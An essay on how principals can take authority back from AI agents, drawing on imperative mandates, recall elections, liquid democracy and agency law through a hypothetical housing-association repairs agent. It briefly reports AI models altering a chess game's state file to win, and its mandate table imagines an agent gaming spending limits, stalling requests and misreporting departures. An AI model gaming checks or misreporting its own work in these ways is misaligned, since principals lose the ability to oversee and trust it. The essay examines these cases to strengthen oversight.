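# Imperative mandates, recall and revocable delegation as templates for replacing AI agents

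## What it means to take authority back from an agent

People and groups who cannot do everything themselves authorize others to act for them. The person or body that gives the authority is the principal, and whoever acts under it is the agent. Clients and their lawyers have this relationship, as do towns and their mayors. Institutions differ in how they let a principal take the authority back. Some bind the agent to instructions and remove an agent who departs from them. Others leave the agent free for a term but allow a vote on early removal, or let each person withdraw their own share of the authority at any moment. People developed these arrangements for human agents, but they might also work for AI agents, which are AI systems that people now authorize to carry out tasks with real effects, such as sending, ordering or paying, on their behalf.

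### Mandates, recall and revocation

An elected representative's authority is called a mandate. Under a free mandate, representatives act on their own judgement for a set term, without binding instructions. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) describes national parliamentarians in Europe as holding this kind of mandate, which makes them legally independent of both their voters and their party. Under an imperative mandate, representatives must follow instructions and can be removed if they depart from them. The constitutions of Italy, France, Germany and Spain prohibit imperative mandates for members of parliament, according to the *Report on the Recall of Mayors and Local Elected Representatives* (2019) by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law.

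These rules draw on two older ideas about what a representative is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* defines a delegate as someone who follows the expressed preferences of constituents, and a trustee as someone who follows their own understanding of the best course. The same choice arises for AI. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried both roles on language models, using 100 invented voter profiles. When the models predicted how these voters would choose on a proposal to increase immigration to the United States, average support was 59 per cent. When the models instead estimated what would serve the voters, with most weight on the long term, support rose to 92 per cent, close to the models' own default position.

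Recall is a formal procedure in which a group of principals removes an agent before the agent's term ends, usually by popular vote. In revocation, one principal withdraws authority that the same principal gave. (The Venice Commission uses "revocation" differently, for the power of a body such as a municipal council to withdraw a mandate.) Dismissal covers both recall and revocation.

Recall and the imperative mandate can both end with a representative out of office, but the Venice Commission distinguishes them by when they operate. Under an imperative mandate, binding instructions govern everything the representative does, whereas recall imposes no instructions and takes effect only if enough voters start the process. The Commission also applies the ban on imperative mandates only to members of deliberative assemblies, who are supposed to reach decisions through debate, and not to mayors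 or presidents. An AI agent that places orders and pays bills looks more like an executive officer than a member of parliament, so the need for debate is a weaker objection to instructing or recalling it.

### The four parts of a power of dismissal

Any power to dismiss an agent has four parts: who holds it, on what grounds they may use it, who decides whether those grounds exist, and what happens next. The holder is often not the one who decides. Since 2015, 10 per cent of a British MP's constituents have been able to force a vote on the MP's seat, but only if the MP has been convicted and sentenced to prison, suspended from the House of Commons for at least ten sitting days, or convicted of making false expenses claims. The constituents hold the power, but the courts and the House decide whether they have grounds to use it.

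The Venice Commission would like this separation between legal and political grounds for removal to apply generally. When the grounds require a legal judgement, it wants a neutral legal body to make that judgement, and it thinks voters are poorly placed to assess whether a deputy has respected the law. When removal is a political matter, voters can decide without a prior finding from anyone else.

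The four arrangements that serve as templates for AI agents have the following parts. Liquid democracy, the least familiar of them, is a voting system in which each person either votes directly or lends their vote to a proxy. The proxy may pass the vote on, and the original voter can take it back at any time.

| | Who holds the power | On what grounds | Who decides | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
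| Imperative mandate | The group that gave the instructions | Departure from the instructions | The group, which must judge whether a departure took place | The group sends someone else, under the same or new instructions |
| Recall election | The voters for the office | Any, unless the law lists grounds | A majority in a popular vote, once enough voters have asked for one | The office falls vacant, and the law provides for a successor |
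| Liquid democracy | Each voter, over that voter's own vote | None needed | That voter alone | The vote returns to the voter; the proxy keeps the votes of others |
| Agency law | The principal | None needed, as a rule | The principal alone, by notice to the agent | The authority ends; the principal may owe damages |

The arrangements differ greatly in how much someone must know to take authority back. To dismiss an agent for disobedience, somebody has to establish what the instruction meant and what the agent did. A voter in a liquid democracy can withdraw a delegation on a hunch, which makes the power easy to use even when the hunch is wrong.

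### Revocation at will in agency law

Private law has the longest practice with principals who change their minds. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an authoritative summary of American law on the subject, defines agency as a relationship in which the agent acts on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. The agent has to comply with lawful instructions, much as under an imperative mandate. But the principal need not wait for disobedience. The principal can revoke the agent's authority whatever the two have agreed, and the revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it, although outsiders who reasonably go on relying on the agent may still have a claim on the principal. (Authority can also end without any decision, for instance when the principal loses mental capacity.)

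English law has the same rule. In the UK Supreme Court case *Bailey and another v Angove's PTY Limited*, Sumption (2016) explained why a principal can revoke an agent's authority even after promising never to do so. An agent can commit the principal as if the principal had agreed in person, and the law accepts this because the agent owes the principal loyalty. Letting the agent continue after the principal has withdrawn would force a relationship of confidence on someone who no longer has that confidence. The authority therefore ends, and the agent can only claim damages for the broken promise.

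The main exception covers authority that protects the agent's own interest. Sumption required that the parties agree the authority is irrevocable, and that its purpose be to secure either a property right of the agent or a debt owed to the agent. For example, a landowner who gives a creditor the power to sell the land and take repayment from the proceeds cannot cancel that power while the debt is outstanding. The reason for the general rule does not apply here, because nobody expected undivided loyalty from the creditor.

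The facts of the case show how narrow the exception is. Angove's, an Australian winemaker, sold wine in Britain through an agent, D&D Wines, which collected payment from the buyers and kept a commission. D&D became insolvent in April 2012 with about A$875,000 in invoices unpaid, and two days later Angove's withdrew D&D's authority to collect. D&D's liquidators argued that D&D needed the authority to recover its commission, and the Court of Appeal agreed. The Supreme Court disagreed because nothing in the contract made the authority irrevocable or turned it into a security, and the buyers had always been free to pay Angove's directly. Sumption held that an agent's wish to go on earning commission is never enough to make the authority irrevocable, but a debt for commission already earned can be, if the parties clearly meant the authority to secure it.

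Legislatures have written similar rules into statute. The Louisiana Civil Code's *Art. 3025. Termination by principal* lets the principal end the agent's authority at any time, but the parties may make that authority irrevocable if it also serves the interest of the agent or a third person.

An AI agent could hardly claim the exception for itself, because software has no debts to collect and no property to protect. The company that supplies the agent might try to claim it. If that company only charges a fee for each transaction, its position is roughly the same as D&D's, and the customer can withdraw the agent's authority. A lender that installs an AI system to collect a borrower's income until the loan is repaid would have a better case.

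All of this is reasoning by analogy. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue that AI agents do not fit the legal category of agent, because the law assumes one principal and one agent, while the trainer, the host, the application developer and the user all steer what an AI agent does. *Agents Aren’t Agents*, an earlier draft of that paper, treats the party that deploys the system as the legal agent. The rule of revocation at will is therefore most certain to apply between people and companies. Whether the withdrawal takes effect in the software is a separate technical question.

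### What AI agents do, and who can withdraw what

By late 2026 consumers can give an AI agent money to spend. An agent can fill a grocery cart and pay if the retailer allows it, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026). In a British trial covered in TechRadar's *Nine Papa John's pizzas, no credit card*, an agent paid for the pizzas directly from a bank account. Roberts (2026), in *AI agents are shopping like never before*, describes a video in which the maker of a snack bar gives her agent $400 to create and run an advertising campaign, including buying images and music. Roberts's main source for rapid adoption is an executive at Mastercard, which sells payment tools for such agents, so how widely agents are used is less certain than what they can do. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic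 AI*, cites Microsoft's Copilot, which can book restaurants and arrange travel while the user does something else.

An invented case helps show who can take what away from an AI agent. The 1,000 tenants of a housing association vote at a general meeting to let an agent run repairs. It ranks the requests, hires contractors and pays them out of the rents. The tenants are the principals. The association's board, which puts the agent to work, is the deployer, and the company that trained the agent's underlying model is the developer.

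A single tenant can withdraw permissions she has given the agent as a user. If she has allowed it to read her calendar and let plumbers in with a door code, she can cancel both, but the agent will still rank everyone's repairs, including hers. Mateescu counts this ability to suspend, modify or revoke among the conditions that make delegation to an AI system legitimate.

The board can withdraw the deployment. It can cancel the agent's access to the bank account, shut the agent down, or keep the agent and switch it to a different model. The developer can withdraw the model itself by no longer supplying it, and every landlord that depends on the model then loses it on the same day. A developer that has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can no longer withdraw it, because anyone with a copy can keep running it.

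A state gave the agent no authority, so it has none to take back. It can instead use the law to control the people and companies involved, for example by forbidding landlords to leave repairs to an AI system or ordering a company to withdraw a model from the national market. These orders apply only within the state's jurisdiction.

These powers do not match the principals' interests. If the tenants persuade the board to drop the agent, the model stays in use elsewhere. The developer can also retire the model for commercial reasons, in which case 1,000 tenants lose an agent they were satisfied with.

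Outsiders who gave an agent no authority can also stop it, as retailers do when they turn AI shoppers away. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who should control an agent's use of a customer's account. They argue that users and suppliers will invest too little in agents if the platform can exclude them at will, but that some of the harm will fall on third parties if users have an unconditional right to send agents in. They favour protected access for agents that meet verifiable requirements, including that the user can revoke the agent's authority.

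### Where an AI agent differs from an elected official

Voters who recall a mayor remove one person from one office, but the repairs agent may be one of thousands of copies of the same model, working for landlords, shops and hospitals whose wishes have little in common. The tenants' vote can end only their own arrangement. A recalled mayor's successor is a different person, but if the tenants' new supplier uses the same model, the replacement agent may well rank repairs much as the old one did.

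Speed also matters, because organisers of a recall need time to collect signatures and hold a vote. A mayor's decisions mostly move slowly enough to allow this, but the agent can rank a request, place an order and pay the bill within seconds. How much harm this does depends on the task. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) distinguish reversible tasks, such as drafting an email, from irreversible ones, such as sending it or deleting a database, and want tighter limits on authority for the second kind. The association can reorder a badly ranked list the next morning, but if the agent pays a contractor who then disappears, the money is lost before tenants can start a petition.

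Removal is also less final. A board that has kept the software and its records can switch a dismissed agent back on exactly as it was. This makes a mistaken dismissal easier to correct than it would be with a person, but it also lets the board quietly reverse a dismissal the tenants had good reason to want. The agent itself has little to lose from being dismissed. Cheong and colleagues point out that an AI agent has no assets, reputation or freedom at stake, so liability cannot deter it. The prospect of removal, which may keep a mayor attentive between elections, would have to motivate the board and the companies behind the agent instead.

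## The case for binding instructions and dismissal for disobedience

Voters find it hard to tell whether a representative is any good. Few follow the work closely, and those who judge by results may blame the wrong person. *Rethinking the Imperative Mandate* (Vandamme, 2024) cites disputed research suggesting that voters punish politicians for droughts and floods. Defenders of the imperative mandate want to give voters an easier question. If a town instructs its mayor to build a swimming pool, voters only have to check whether she is building it, not judge whether she is a wise administrator. If she isn't building it, they can replace her.

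Defenders also worry about capable agents who have interests of their own. The political theorist Bruno Leipold, writing in Hanusch and Katsman's *Seeds for Democratic Futures* (2024), argues that the power of money makes politicians likelier to serve the rich than to keep their promises. Vandamme argues more narrowly that politicians try to honour most of their promises, but because they face no direct penalty for breaking one, they can keep the easy ones and drop those that would hurt powerful allies. He cites studies from several countries in which representatives sided with the wealthy more than with the majority when the two disagreed, though he notes that other studies find otherwise.

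Both arguments apply to AI agents. Tenants who know nothing about language models can see that the repairs agent paid £3,000 when its limit was £2,000. They do not need to know why, or whether another model would do better. If this kind of check works, a principal can have a sound reason to dismiss an agent without being able to judge its quality.

### From medieval assemblies to the Paris Commune

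Medieval towns and estates often sent delegates to assemblies with written powers that limited what they could agree to. A delegate who met an unexpected demand had to go home for new instructions. Kings who needed taxes found this slow. When Edward I of England summoned a parliament in 1295, he told the counties and towns to give their delegates full power to consent, so that business would not stall.

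Rousseau turned this practice into a principle. In *The Social Contract* (1762) he argued that a people cannot transfer its will to anyone else, so its deputies are only its agents, and no law is valid until the people have ratified it in person. In his later advice on the government of Poland, he accepted that the country was too large for its people to assemble, and proposed that regional assemblies give their deputies exact instructions and call them to account afterwards. An assembly could punish a disobedient deputy severely, but it would still have to obey the law the deputy had helped to pass.

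Leipold recounts that at the start of the French Revolution, in 1789, most deputies came to the Estates General with instructions from their constituents, and many of these required them to vote separately as clergy, nobles or commoners. The deputies set the instructions aside when they formed a single National Assembly. Reformers welcomed this at first, because the instructions had protected the privileges of the clergy and the nobility. Some radicals then noticed that the deputies no longer answered to anybody. Jean-François Varlet, one of the most radical, published a project for a "special and imperative mandate" in 1792. He wanted the people to elect their agents and then draft mandates for them, so that the agents could not replace the people's will with their own. Leipold says the constitution of 1793, which never took effect, allowed such mandates, although its Article 29 also made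 each deputy a deputy of the whole nation.

Defenders of the imperative mandate often point to the Paris Commune, the revolutionary council that governed the city for two months in the spring of 1871. Much of its reputation comes from Marx's *The Civil War in France*, finished within days of the Commune's defeat. Marx described the city's councillors as "responsible and revocable at short terms", but he wrote about the imperative mandate as part of a plan for the rest of France, which he acknowledged the Commune had no time to develop. Under this plan, rural communities would send delegates to a district assembly, and the district assemblies would send deputies to Paris. Each delegate would be bound by formal instructions and revocable at any time.

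The revolutionaries of the Paris Commune promised Parisians a right of recall. *Une démocratie authentique*, a text from an association that commemorates the Commune, quotes an appeal of 22 March in which the Central Committee of the National Guard described members of the municipal assembly as revocable and accountable. Martelli (2021) also says that the Commune provided for recall.

Leipold writes that the Commune's deputies had imperative mandates, but the journalist Prosper-Olivier Lissagaray, who took part in the Commune, remembered very few. He writes in *History of the Paris Commune of 1871* that only two or three of the city's twenty districts gave their councillors any sort of mandate, and that voters chose names instead of a programme. His account is the better evidence because he had no motive to play down the mandates that existed. He supported the Commune, thought a mandate indispensable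 and blamed the voters for failing to write one. He also reports that the council voted to meet in secret. It reversed the decision two weeks later but never admitted the public, so even voters who had given instructions would have had to rely on shortened reports in the official newspaper to check on their councillor.

No district seems to have recalled its councillor. The 22 seats vacant by 30 March were empty because members had resigned or had won in two districts. One of these members, Pierre Tirard, left at the first sitting because, he said, his voters had given him a purely municipal mandate and the council was exceeding it. Some of his colleagues wanted to declare his mandate forfeited. In the one expulsion Marx mentions, the council rather than the voters removed a member called Blanchet, who had got in under a false name and had once gone to prison for bankruptcy. The council also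 dismissed and arrested generals it suspected of neglecting their duties. Two months in a besieged city is too short a time for the lack of recalls to count against the idea, but the Commune offers no evidence in its favour either.

Marx's own argument for recall was more about competence than obedience. He compared voters to an employer choosing workers and managers, and wrote that companies usually know how to put the right person in the right place and correct a mistake quickly. That requires the employer to judge how well people work, a judgement that binding instructions should make unnecessary.

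### Who controlled recall in the Soviet Union

The Bolsheviks took up Marx's praise of the Commune and wrote recall into law within weeks of seizing power. A decree of November 1917, drafted by Lenin, let local soviets (councils of workers', soldiers' and peasants' deputies) call new elections to any representative body, and required them to do so if more than half the voters in a constituency asked. The decree covered the Constituent Assembly, for which Russians were then voting and in which the Bolsheviks would soon be a minority. The Bolsheviks dissolved the assembly in January 1918 after a single sitting, so they did not need to use recall against it.

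The constitution of 1918 gave voters the right to recall their deputies to the soviets at any time. But that spring, the authorities dissolved several provincial soviets in which the Bolsheviks' socialist rivals had won majorities. The constitution of 1936 kept the right of recall, but until 1959 there was no law on how to recall a deputy of the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet Union's highest body. Under that year's law, official organisations and workplace meetings could propose a recall, and voters decided by a show of hands. The Communist Party controlled the organisations and had already approved the only candidate for each seat. The party could therefore use recall to remove deputies who had displeased it, while voters had no realistic way to remove a deputy the party wanted to keep.

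A landlord could set up the same arrangement for an AI repairs agent. If the tenants may dismiss the agent for disobedience, but only the board can see the payment records or propose dismissal at a meeting, the board decides when the agent has disobeyed.

### Commercy: a mandate without a sanction

An imperative mandate also requires a body that can give instructions. Tomba (2018), in *Who's Afraid of the Imperative Mandate?*, argues that the mandate presupposes many local assemblies with political authority of their own and is therefore incompatible with the modern state. Residents of Commercy, a town of about 5,400 people in north-eastern France, tried to build such an assembly within the existing law. Van Outryve (2025), in *The electoral strategy of libertarian municipalism*, did 36 days of fieldwork with them between 2018 and 2020 and interviewed members of the group before and after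 the town's election.

The group came out of the Yellow Vests, a nationwide protest movement that began in November 2018 over a fuel tax. The group's members met daily in a shack they had built on the main square. They called on groups elsewhere to refuse representatives or, if they had to have delegates, to give them imperative and recallable mandates. In 2020 they ran 31 candidates for the town council on a single promise that anyone elected would vote as an open assembly of residents had decided.

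French law gave them no way to enforce this. The constitution makes any imperative mandate void, and voters cannot remove a councillor before the end of the term. The candidates therefore signed a public charter promising to obey the assembly's decisions, but it set no penalty for breaking that promise. When Van Outryve asked what would happen to a councillor who ignored the assembly, several members thought the group should expel the person, though they did not know how. Others relied on trust, or thought the town was so small that a councillor who betrayed the group would not dare to look the others in the face. One member said, "in politics, I don't really trust morality," and expected that nothing would happen.

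Nobody found out who was right, because on 15 March 2020 the list won 9.77 per cent of the vote and missed the second round by four votes. Van Outryve considers an imperative mandate ineffective when the people who gave it cannot remove the delegate, and sees the group's emphasis on trustworthy candidates as a substitute for that power. According to Leipold, only a minority of the mandate's defenders have thought shame enough to enforce it. Others have proposed fines, lower pay and even prison, but most have relied on recall.

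Fines and shame cannot deter an AI agent, because it has nothing of its own to lose. Social pressure could still work on members of the board, who may meet the tenants on the stairs.

### Four objections to binding instructions

Vandamme gives four reasons for leaving representatives some independence. He thinks these reasons rule out a strict mandate, under which any departure from instructions leads to removal, but he accepts that few people have defended such a mandate.

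Voters cannot foresee everything. Vandamme imagines a government with a mandate to cut public spending that then faces a pandemic, when people who cannot work need income support. Defenders reply that instructions bind only on the matters they cover, and that a delegate can ask for new ones. Asking is practical if the assembly is small and meets often, but a mass electorate cannot gather each time something changes. The repairs agent can send the board a question within a second, but it may wait hours for an answer if a pipe bursts at three in the morning, so the tenants would do better to give it a standing instruction for emergencies.

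Representatives may also know more than the people who instruct them. For example, a party that promises a sports stadium may win the election, commission a feasibility study and learn that the stadium is a bad idea. Defenders of binding instructions can answer that voters should set the goal and leave the means open, and that a representative who has learned something new can explain it. This works only to the extent that people can follow the explanation. Tenants can follow an argument about the price of boilers, but perhaps not one that rests on thousands of maintenance records. People also have reason not to defer too quickly to an AI agent's judgment, because the language models that Fulay and colleagues tried as trustees came out close to the models' own default position.

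The objection about minorities arises because a majority writes the instructions. Vandamme's example is a popular reform of unemployment benefits. While the government is drafting it, an association of unemployed people points out an unfair effect that nobody had anticipated, and the government ought to be free to change course. But he acknowledges that the same freedom lets private lobbies pull a government away from its promises. Another way to protect minorities is to limit what the instructions can decide. If the tenants vote to rank repairs by the number of households affected, a lift that only one wheelchair user needs will always come last. A law against discrimination can override that vote without giving the agent a general freedom to disobey.

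Finally, delegates with fixed positions cannot bargain. Under proportional representation, parties usually have to govern in coalition, which they cannot do if each is bound to its whole programme. Delegates could go back and forth between the negotiations and their assemblies, but Vandamme thinks this would be far too slow when negotiation is constant. A better reply, which he takes from Van Outryve's earlier work, is to treat the mandate as a set of limits within which the delegate is free to decide. People already instruct agents this way when they buy a house, by naming the highest price they will pay and letting the agent negotiate.

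Each of these replies makes the instruction looser, which makes it harder to show that an agent has disobeyed. If the tenants tell their agent to spend no more than £2,000 on a boiler, they can check the bill, but if they tell it to get a fair price, they have to know what boilers cost to judge whether it did.

### Vandamme's Semi-Directed Mandate

Vandamme's own proposal, the Semi-Directed Mandate, is meant to keep the instructions clear while allowing departures from them for good reasons. He designed it mainly for systems in which one party or person wins enough power to carry out a programme.

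Before the election, each party or candidate publishes a full platform and a list of six to ten key proposals, which appear on the ballot. Voters receive the ballots a few days in advance. In the voting booth, they choose a party or candidate and then approve or reject each of its key proposals. A proposal left unmarked counts as approved, so a party cannot use a lack of ticks as an excuse for dropping its promises.

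The count sorts the proposals into three groups. Suppose a party wins 1,000 votes. If 300 of its voters approve a proposal, 200 reject it and 500 leave it unmarked, the proposal becomes a mandate, because more people approved it than rejected it. If 200 approve and 300 reject, the party may still carry out the proposal but has no duty to. If more than 500 reject it, the party must not carry it out.

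Even a mandate creates no legal duty to act. A government that fails to deliver has to justify itself in public, for example by showing that circumstances have changed or that the plan would harm a minority. If voters do not accept the justification, they can start a recall. Mayors, governors and presidents would face a vote on their own removal, while a national government would face an early general election. Vandamme also allows the recall of individual representatives for corruption and other misconduct, which he treats as breaches of an implicit promise, but not for unpopularity alone.

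Vandamme adds several safeguards because opposition parties often misuse recall. Organisers would need many signatures and could not start a recall in the first two years of a term, and members of opposition parties might have to stay out of it. A jury of citizens would first check that the complaint concerned a broken key promise or misconduct. He also expects these limited grounds to discourage opponents. A party that opposes a promised railway, for example, has little reason to start a recall over the failure to build it, since the recall may frighten the government into building it. In a summary of the article, he acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the proposal and that the risk of misuse remains.

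The ballot is the strongest part of the design. Few voters will read a long manifesto (Labour's in 2019 ran to 105 pages), but many could remember eight promises and ask what became of them. Vandamme also wants voters to judge a government by its actions rather than their results. A government with a mandate to invest in social services has to show that it is investing, which voters can see sooner and more easily than whether the investment worked.

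The duty to justify departures brings back much of the difficulty that instructions were supposed to remove. Voters can easily tell whether a railway was built, but it is harder for them to judge whether cancelling it after the geological survey was right, and Vandamme makes them the final judges of both. He quotes the political theorist Annabelle Lever's point that citizens cannot know much of what legislators tried but failed to do because others would not cooperate. The problem could be worse with an AI agent, because a language model can easily produce a fluent justification for almost any decision. The tenants would need to see the facts behind the justification, such as the survey or the rejected quotes, from a source other than the agent.

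### Where obedience is easy to check

Binding instructions work best when the task is narrow and the principal can see exactly what the agent did. American presidential electors have such a task. Voters in each state choose electors who have promised to support a particular candidate, and the electors then cast the votes that formally decide the presidency. In 2016 three electors from Washington State who had pledged to vote for Hillary Clinton voted for Colin Powell, and the state fined them $1,000 each. The US Supreme Court unanimously upheld the fines in *Chiafalo v. Washington* (2020). In a companion case it sided with Colorado, which had rejected one elector's attempted vote for John Kasich and replaced the elector.

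Officials in both states could identify disobedience by comparing the name on the ballot with the name in the pledge, so they did not have to assess the electors' judgement. Colorado could also act before the vote counted, which meant the disobedience had no effect, whereas Rousseau's Polish assemblies could only punish the deputy while the law stayed in force.

Even this simple mandate doesn't cover every case. In 1872 the losing candidate, Horace Greeley, died after the election but before the electors voted, and most of his electors chose other people. In *Chiafalo* the Supreme Court expressly left open whether a state could hold electors to a dead candidate. Some state laws release electors from their pledge if the candidate dies.

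Members of Germany's Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, act on instructions, unlike members of the Bundestag, who have a free mandate. Each state government appoints its Bundesrat members from its own ranks and can recall them at any time. A state has three to six votes and must cast them all the same way, usually as its cabinet decided beforehand. Members vote openly, so the cabinet can easily tell whether they followed instructions.

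A vote in 2002 shows how visible a departure from instructions can be. The two parties governing Brandenburg disagreed about an immigration bill, and in the Bundesrat one of the state's ministers called out yes and another no. The president of the Bundesrat counted the state's votes as a yes, and the bill passed. The Federal Constitutional Court annulled the law that December because Brandenburg had not cast a uniform vote. However, the constitution frees Bundesrat members from instructions when they sit on the joint Mediation Committee, where the two chambers bargain over bills they disagree about.

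In both institutions the instruction is only a word or two long, and the principal is a government with staff who know the procedure. Some instructions to an AI agent are just as simple. If the board sets a payment limit at the bank, the bank can refuse a larger payment before any money moves, much as Colorado refused the elector's vote. Most of what the tenants want from their agent is harder to state so briefly.

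### A mandate for the repairs agent

Suppose that the tenants' general meeting adopts the following mandate and resolves that the board must dismiss the agent if it breaks any clause.

| Clause | Can tenants check it? | How the agent could comply and still fail them |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay no more than £2,000 for any job without the board's approval. | Yes, from the bank statements and invoices | It divides a £3,600 roof repair into two jobs of £1,800. |
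| 2. Answer every request within two working days. | Yes, each tenant for their own requests | It answers on time that the request is "under review", and leaves it there. |
| 3. Send someone within 24 hours if a home loses heating or water. | Yes, the tenant knows whether anybody came | It sends a contractor who looks at the boiler and leaves without the part. |
| 4. Get three quotes for any job above £500. | Partly, if the board publishes the quotes | It asks two firms that always charge far more than its usual contractor. |
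| 5. Rank all other repairs by need. | Hardly, because tenants do not see one another's homes | It gives priority to tenants who describe their problems well. |
| 6. Choose repairs that give good value over ten years. | No, not for years | It repeatedly patches a pipe that it should replace. |
| 7. Report any departure from these clauses. | Only if another record reveals the departure | It reports trivial departures and classes the serious ones as compliance. |

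The tenants can check amounts, dates and visits fairly well. They have much more trouble checking need and value, which are largely what they set up the agent to get right. It also matters who keeps the records. Bank statements come from the bank, but if the agent keeps the log of requests, tenants who use it to check clause 2 are relying on the agent they are checking.

An agent can exploit a clause without being malicious. In early 2025 the research group Palisade Research told several AI models to win a game against a strong chess program but did not say they had to do it by playing chess. Some of the models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, altered the file that stored the positions of the pieces.

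The tenants could add a clause telling the agent to follow the purpose of the mandate as well as its wording. Dividing the roof repair would then be a breach. But to enforce the clause, someone who knows enough about roofs has to decide whether the work was one job or two. A defender of the mandate would answer that once the tenants have seen the trick, they can write that payments to one contractor for one part of the building count as a single job.

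Such amendments help only with failures that somebody notices. If the agent follows every clause for a year and the building ends up in worse repair, a tenant may suspect that another agent would have done better. But the agent has not disobeyed, so under this mandate the tenants have no ground for dismissal.

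## The case for free representatives who can be removed by a recall vote

Tenants could use a recall vote to replace an agent that hasn't broken any rule, even if they only suspect that another would do better. The agent works without detailed instructions, but tenants can vote to remove it early if enough of them lose confidence in it. The political version combines a free mandate with early recall. Its defenders want representatives to use their own judgement but don't want voters to wait years to replace one who judges badly.

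### Burke and Sieyès on free representatives

Edmund Burke had just won a seat in Parliament for Bristol when the city's other member told voters that he ought to follow their instructions. Burke disagreed in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* on 3 November 1774. He accepted that a member should give his constituents' wishes great weight and put their interests before his own. But he argued that a member also owes them his judgement, and betrays them if he sacrifices it to their opinion. If voters settle a question before Parliament debates it, he said, the people who decide may be 300 miles from the people who hear the arguments. He also thought that a member had to resist his own city when its interests conflicted with those of the whole nation.

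Many in Bristol disliked Burke's support for freer trade with Ireland in 1778, but voters had no remedy until the next election in 1780, when he withdrew because he expected to lose.

Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès told the French National Assembly on 7 September 1789 that constituents should have complete power over the person of their deputies but none over legislation. His speech is recorded in Sillery and Sieyès, *Reprise de la discussion sur l'organisation du pouvoir législatif*. He argued that if deputies only delivered opinions their districts had already formed, France would need couriers and not an assembly. Even in the strictest democracy, he added, citizens meet to hear one another and change their minds, rather than fixing their opinions at home the night before and going home to start again if no majority appears. Recall fits this division well, because it gives voters power over who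 holds the office and leaves the decisions to whoever holds it.

*Reprise de la discussion sur les mandats impératifs* (Barrère de Vieuzac, Lally-Tollendal and colleagues) records an argument that the deputy Bertrand Barère had made two months earlier. He said that a private person may bind an agent who handles his personal affairs, because nobody else's interests are at stake, but a district may not bind its deputy in the same way, because the assembly makes law for everyone. The repairs agent resembles both the private agent and the deputy. It serves only the 1,000 tenants, so their general meeting can instruct it much as a private person would. But if the tenants on one staircase ordered it to repair their stairs first, they would be acting like a district that binds its deputy, which Barère opposed.

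### Why the Venice Commission accepts recall for mayors

Many constitutions adopted the French rule, and some courts have concluded that it also protects legislators from recall. The Venice Commission cites a 2012 judgment in which Moldova's Constitutional Court held that voters dissatisfied with a member of parliament can only refuse to re-elect that person. Lithuania's Constitutional Court has also ruled that voters have no right to recall a member of parliament. In 2017, however, the Moldovan court suggested that Moldova's ban on imperative mandates covers only the national parliament, which left room for a law on recalling mayors.

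The Commission accepts recall for directly elected mayors as an exceptional corrective rather than a standing constraint like the imperative mandate. It thinks recall could make officials more responsive between elections and could settle conflicts between a mayor and a council when voters have elected both. But it warns that parties could use recall against their competitors, and that officials who fear removal may avoid necessary decisions.

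An official can feel the threat of recall every day, even if recall votes are only occasional. The Commission acknowledged this in a 2017 opinion on a Moldovan proposal to let voters recall members of parliament, writing that such a system might, in some political contexts, function as an imperative mandate. Vandamme, in *Rethinking the Imperative Mandate*, treats the constant pressure as a benefit, because politicians cannot count on voters forgetting what they did early in the term, and those who are not allowed to stand again still have a reason to behave well. The strength of the pressure depends largely on how easily voters can start and win a recall.

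### How a recall works, stage by stage

Organisers usually begin by stating why they want the official removed. They may have to wait until the official has held office for some time, and then they collect signatures within a fixed period. If they collect enough, the recall goes to a vote, sometimes with a minimum turnout. California, Colombia, Peru and Taiwan have very different rules for these stages.

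| | California, for a governor in 2021 | Colombia, for a mayor since 2015 | Peru, for local officials up to 2013 | Taiwan, for a legislator in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Any stated reason | Any departure from the programme the mayor registered as a candidate | Dissatisfaction was enough | Any stated reason |
| Waiting period | None | First year, and none in the last year | First year, and none in the last year | First year |
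| Signatures | 12% of the votes cast in the last election for governor | 30% of the votes the mayor won | 25% of registered voters | 1% of registered voters to propose a recall, then 10% |
| Time to collect | 160 days | Six months | No limit | 60 days for the 10% |
| Vote | Majority | Majority, if turnout reaches 40% of the valid votes cast when the mayor won office | Majority, if half of registered voters took part (from 2009) | Majority, if at least 25% of registered voters vote for removal |

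A recall is easy to start when the law doesn't limit the grounds for it, because nobody has to prove anything. The Venice Commission still advises against listing permissible grounds in law, because a list risks confusing political with legal responsibility. It relies on strict procedural requirements, such as a high signature threshold, to prevent excessive use of recall. Vandamme would rather limit the grounds to broken key promises and misconduct. Ecuador has tried something similar: an electoral body judges whether the organisers' reasons are good enough. Welp and Castellanos, in *Understanding the Use of Recall Referendums*, found that the number of recalls there rose from none to hundreds and then fell to a few as the rules changed. They worry that unelected officials now make what is really a political judgement.

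A waiting period gives new officials time to show what they can do, but it also protects someone who does serious damage in the first month. Bolivia and Venezuela allow recall only in the second half of the term.

The signature percentages are hard to compare because countries calculate them from different totals. In a town with 1,000 registered voters, where 600 voted in the last election and 300 chose the winner, California's formula would require 72 signatures, Colombia's 90, Taiwan's 100 and Peru's 250. Peru had the highest requirement of the four but still became the world's heaviest user of local recall. Most of its recalls took place in very small communities, where organisers could reach a quarter of the voters on foot and had no deadline for doing so.

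The time allowed for collecting signatures can decide whether a recall petition succeeds. The organisers of the 2021 recall in California needed 1,495,709 valid signatures to force a vote on Governor Gavin Newsom. In November 2020 they were well short, with their deadline days away, when a judge gave them four more months because of the pandemic. They eventually submitted more than 1.7 million valid signatures.

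A minimum turnout rule can let a minority block a recall by not voting. In 2013 opponents of the mayor of Warsaw forced a recall vote that needed a turnout of 29 per cent. The mayor belonged to the governing party, which called for a boycott. Turnout reached only 25 per cent, and the mayor stayed in office. Suppose the tenants had a similar rule that required at least 400 of them to vote. If 260 want the agent removed and 200 want to keep it, the recall succeeds when everyone votes. But if the 200 don't vote, turnout is only 260 and the agent stays.

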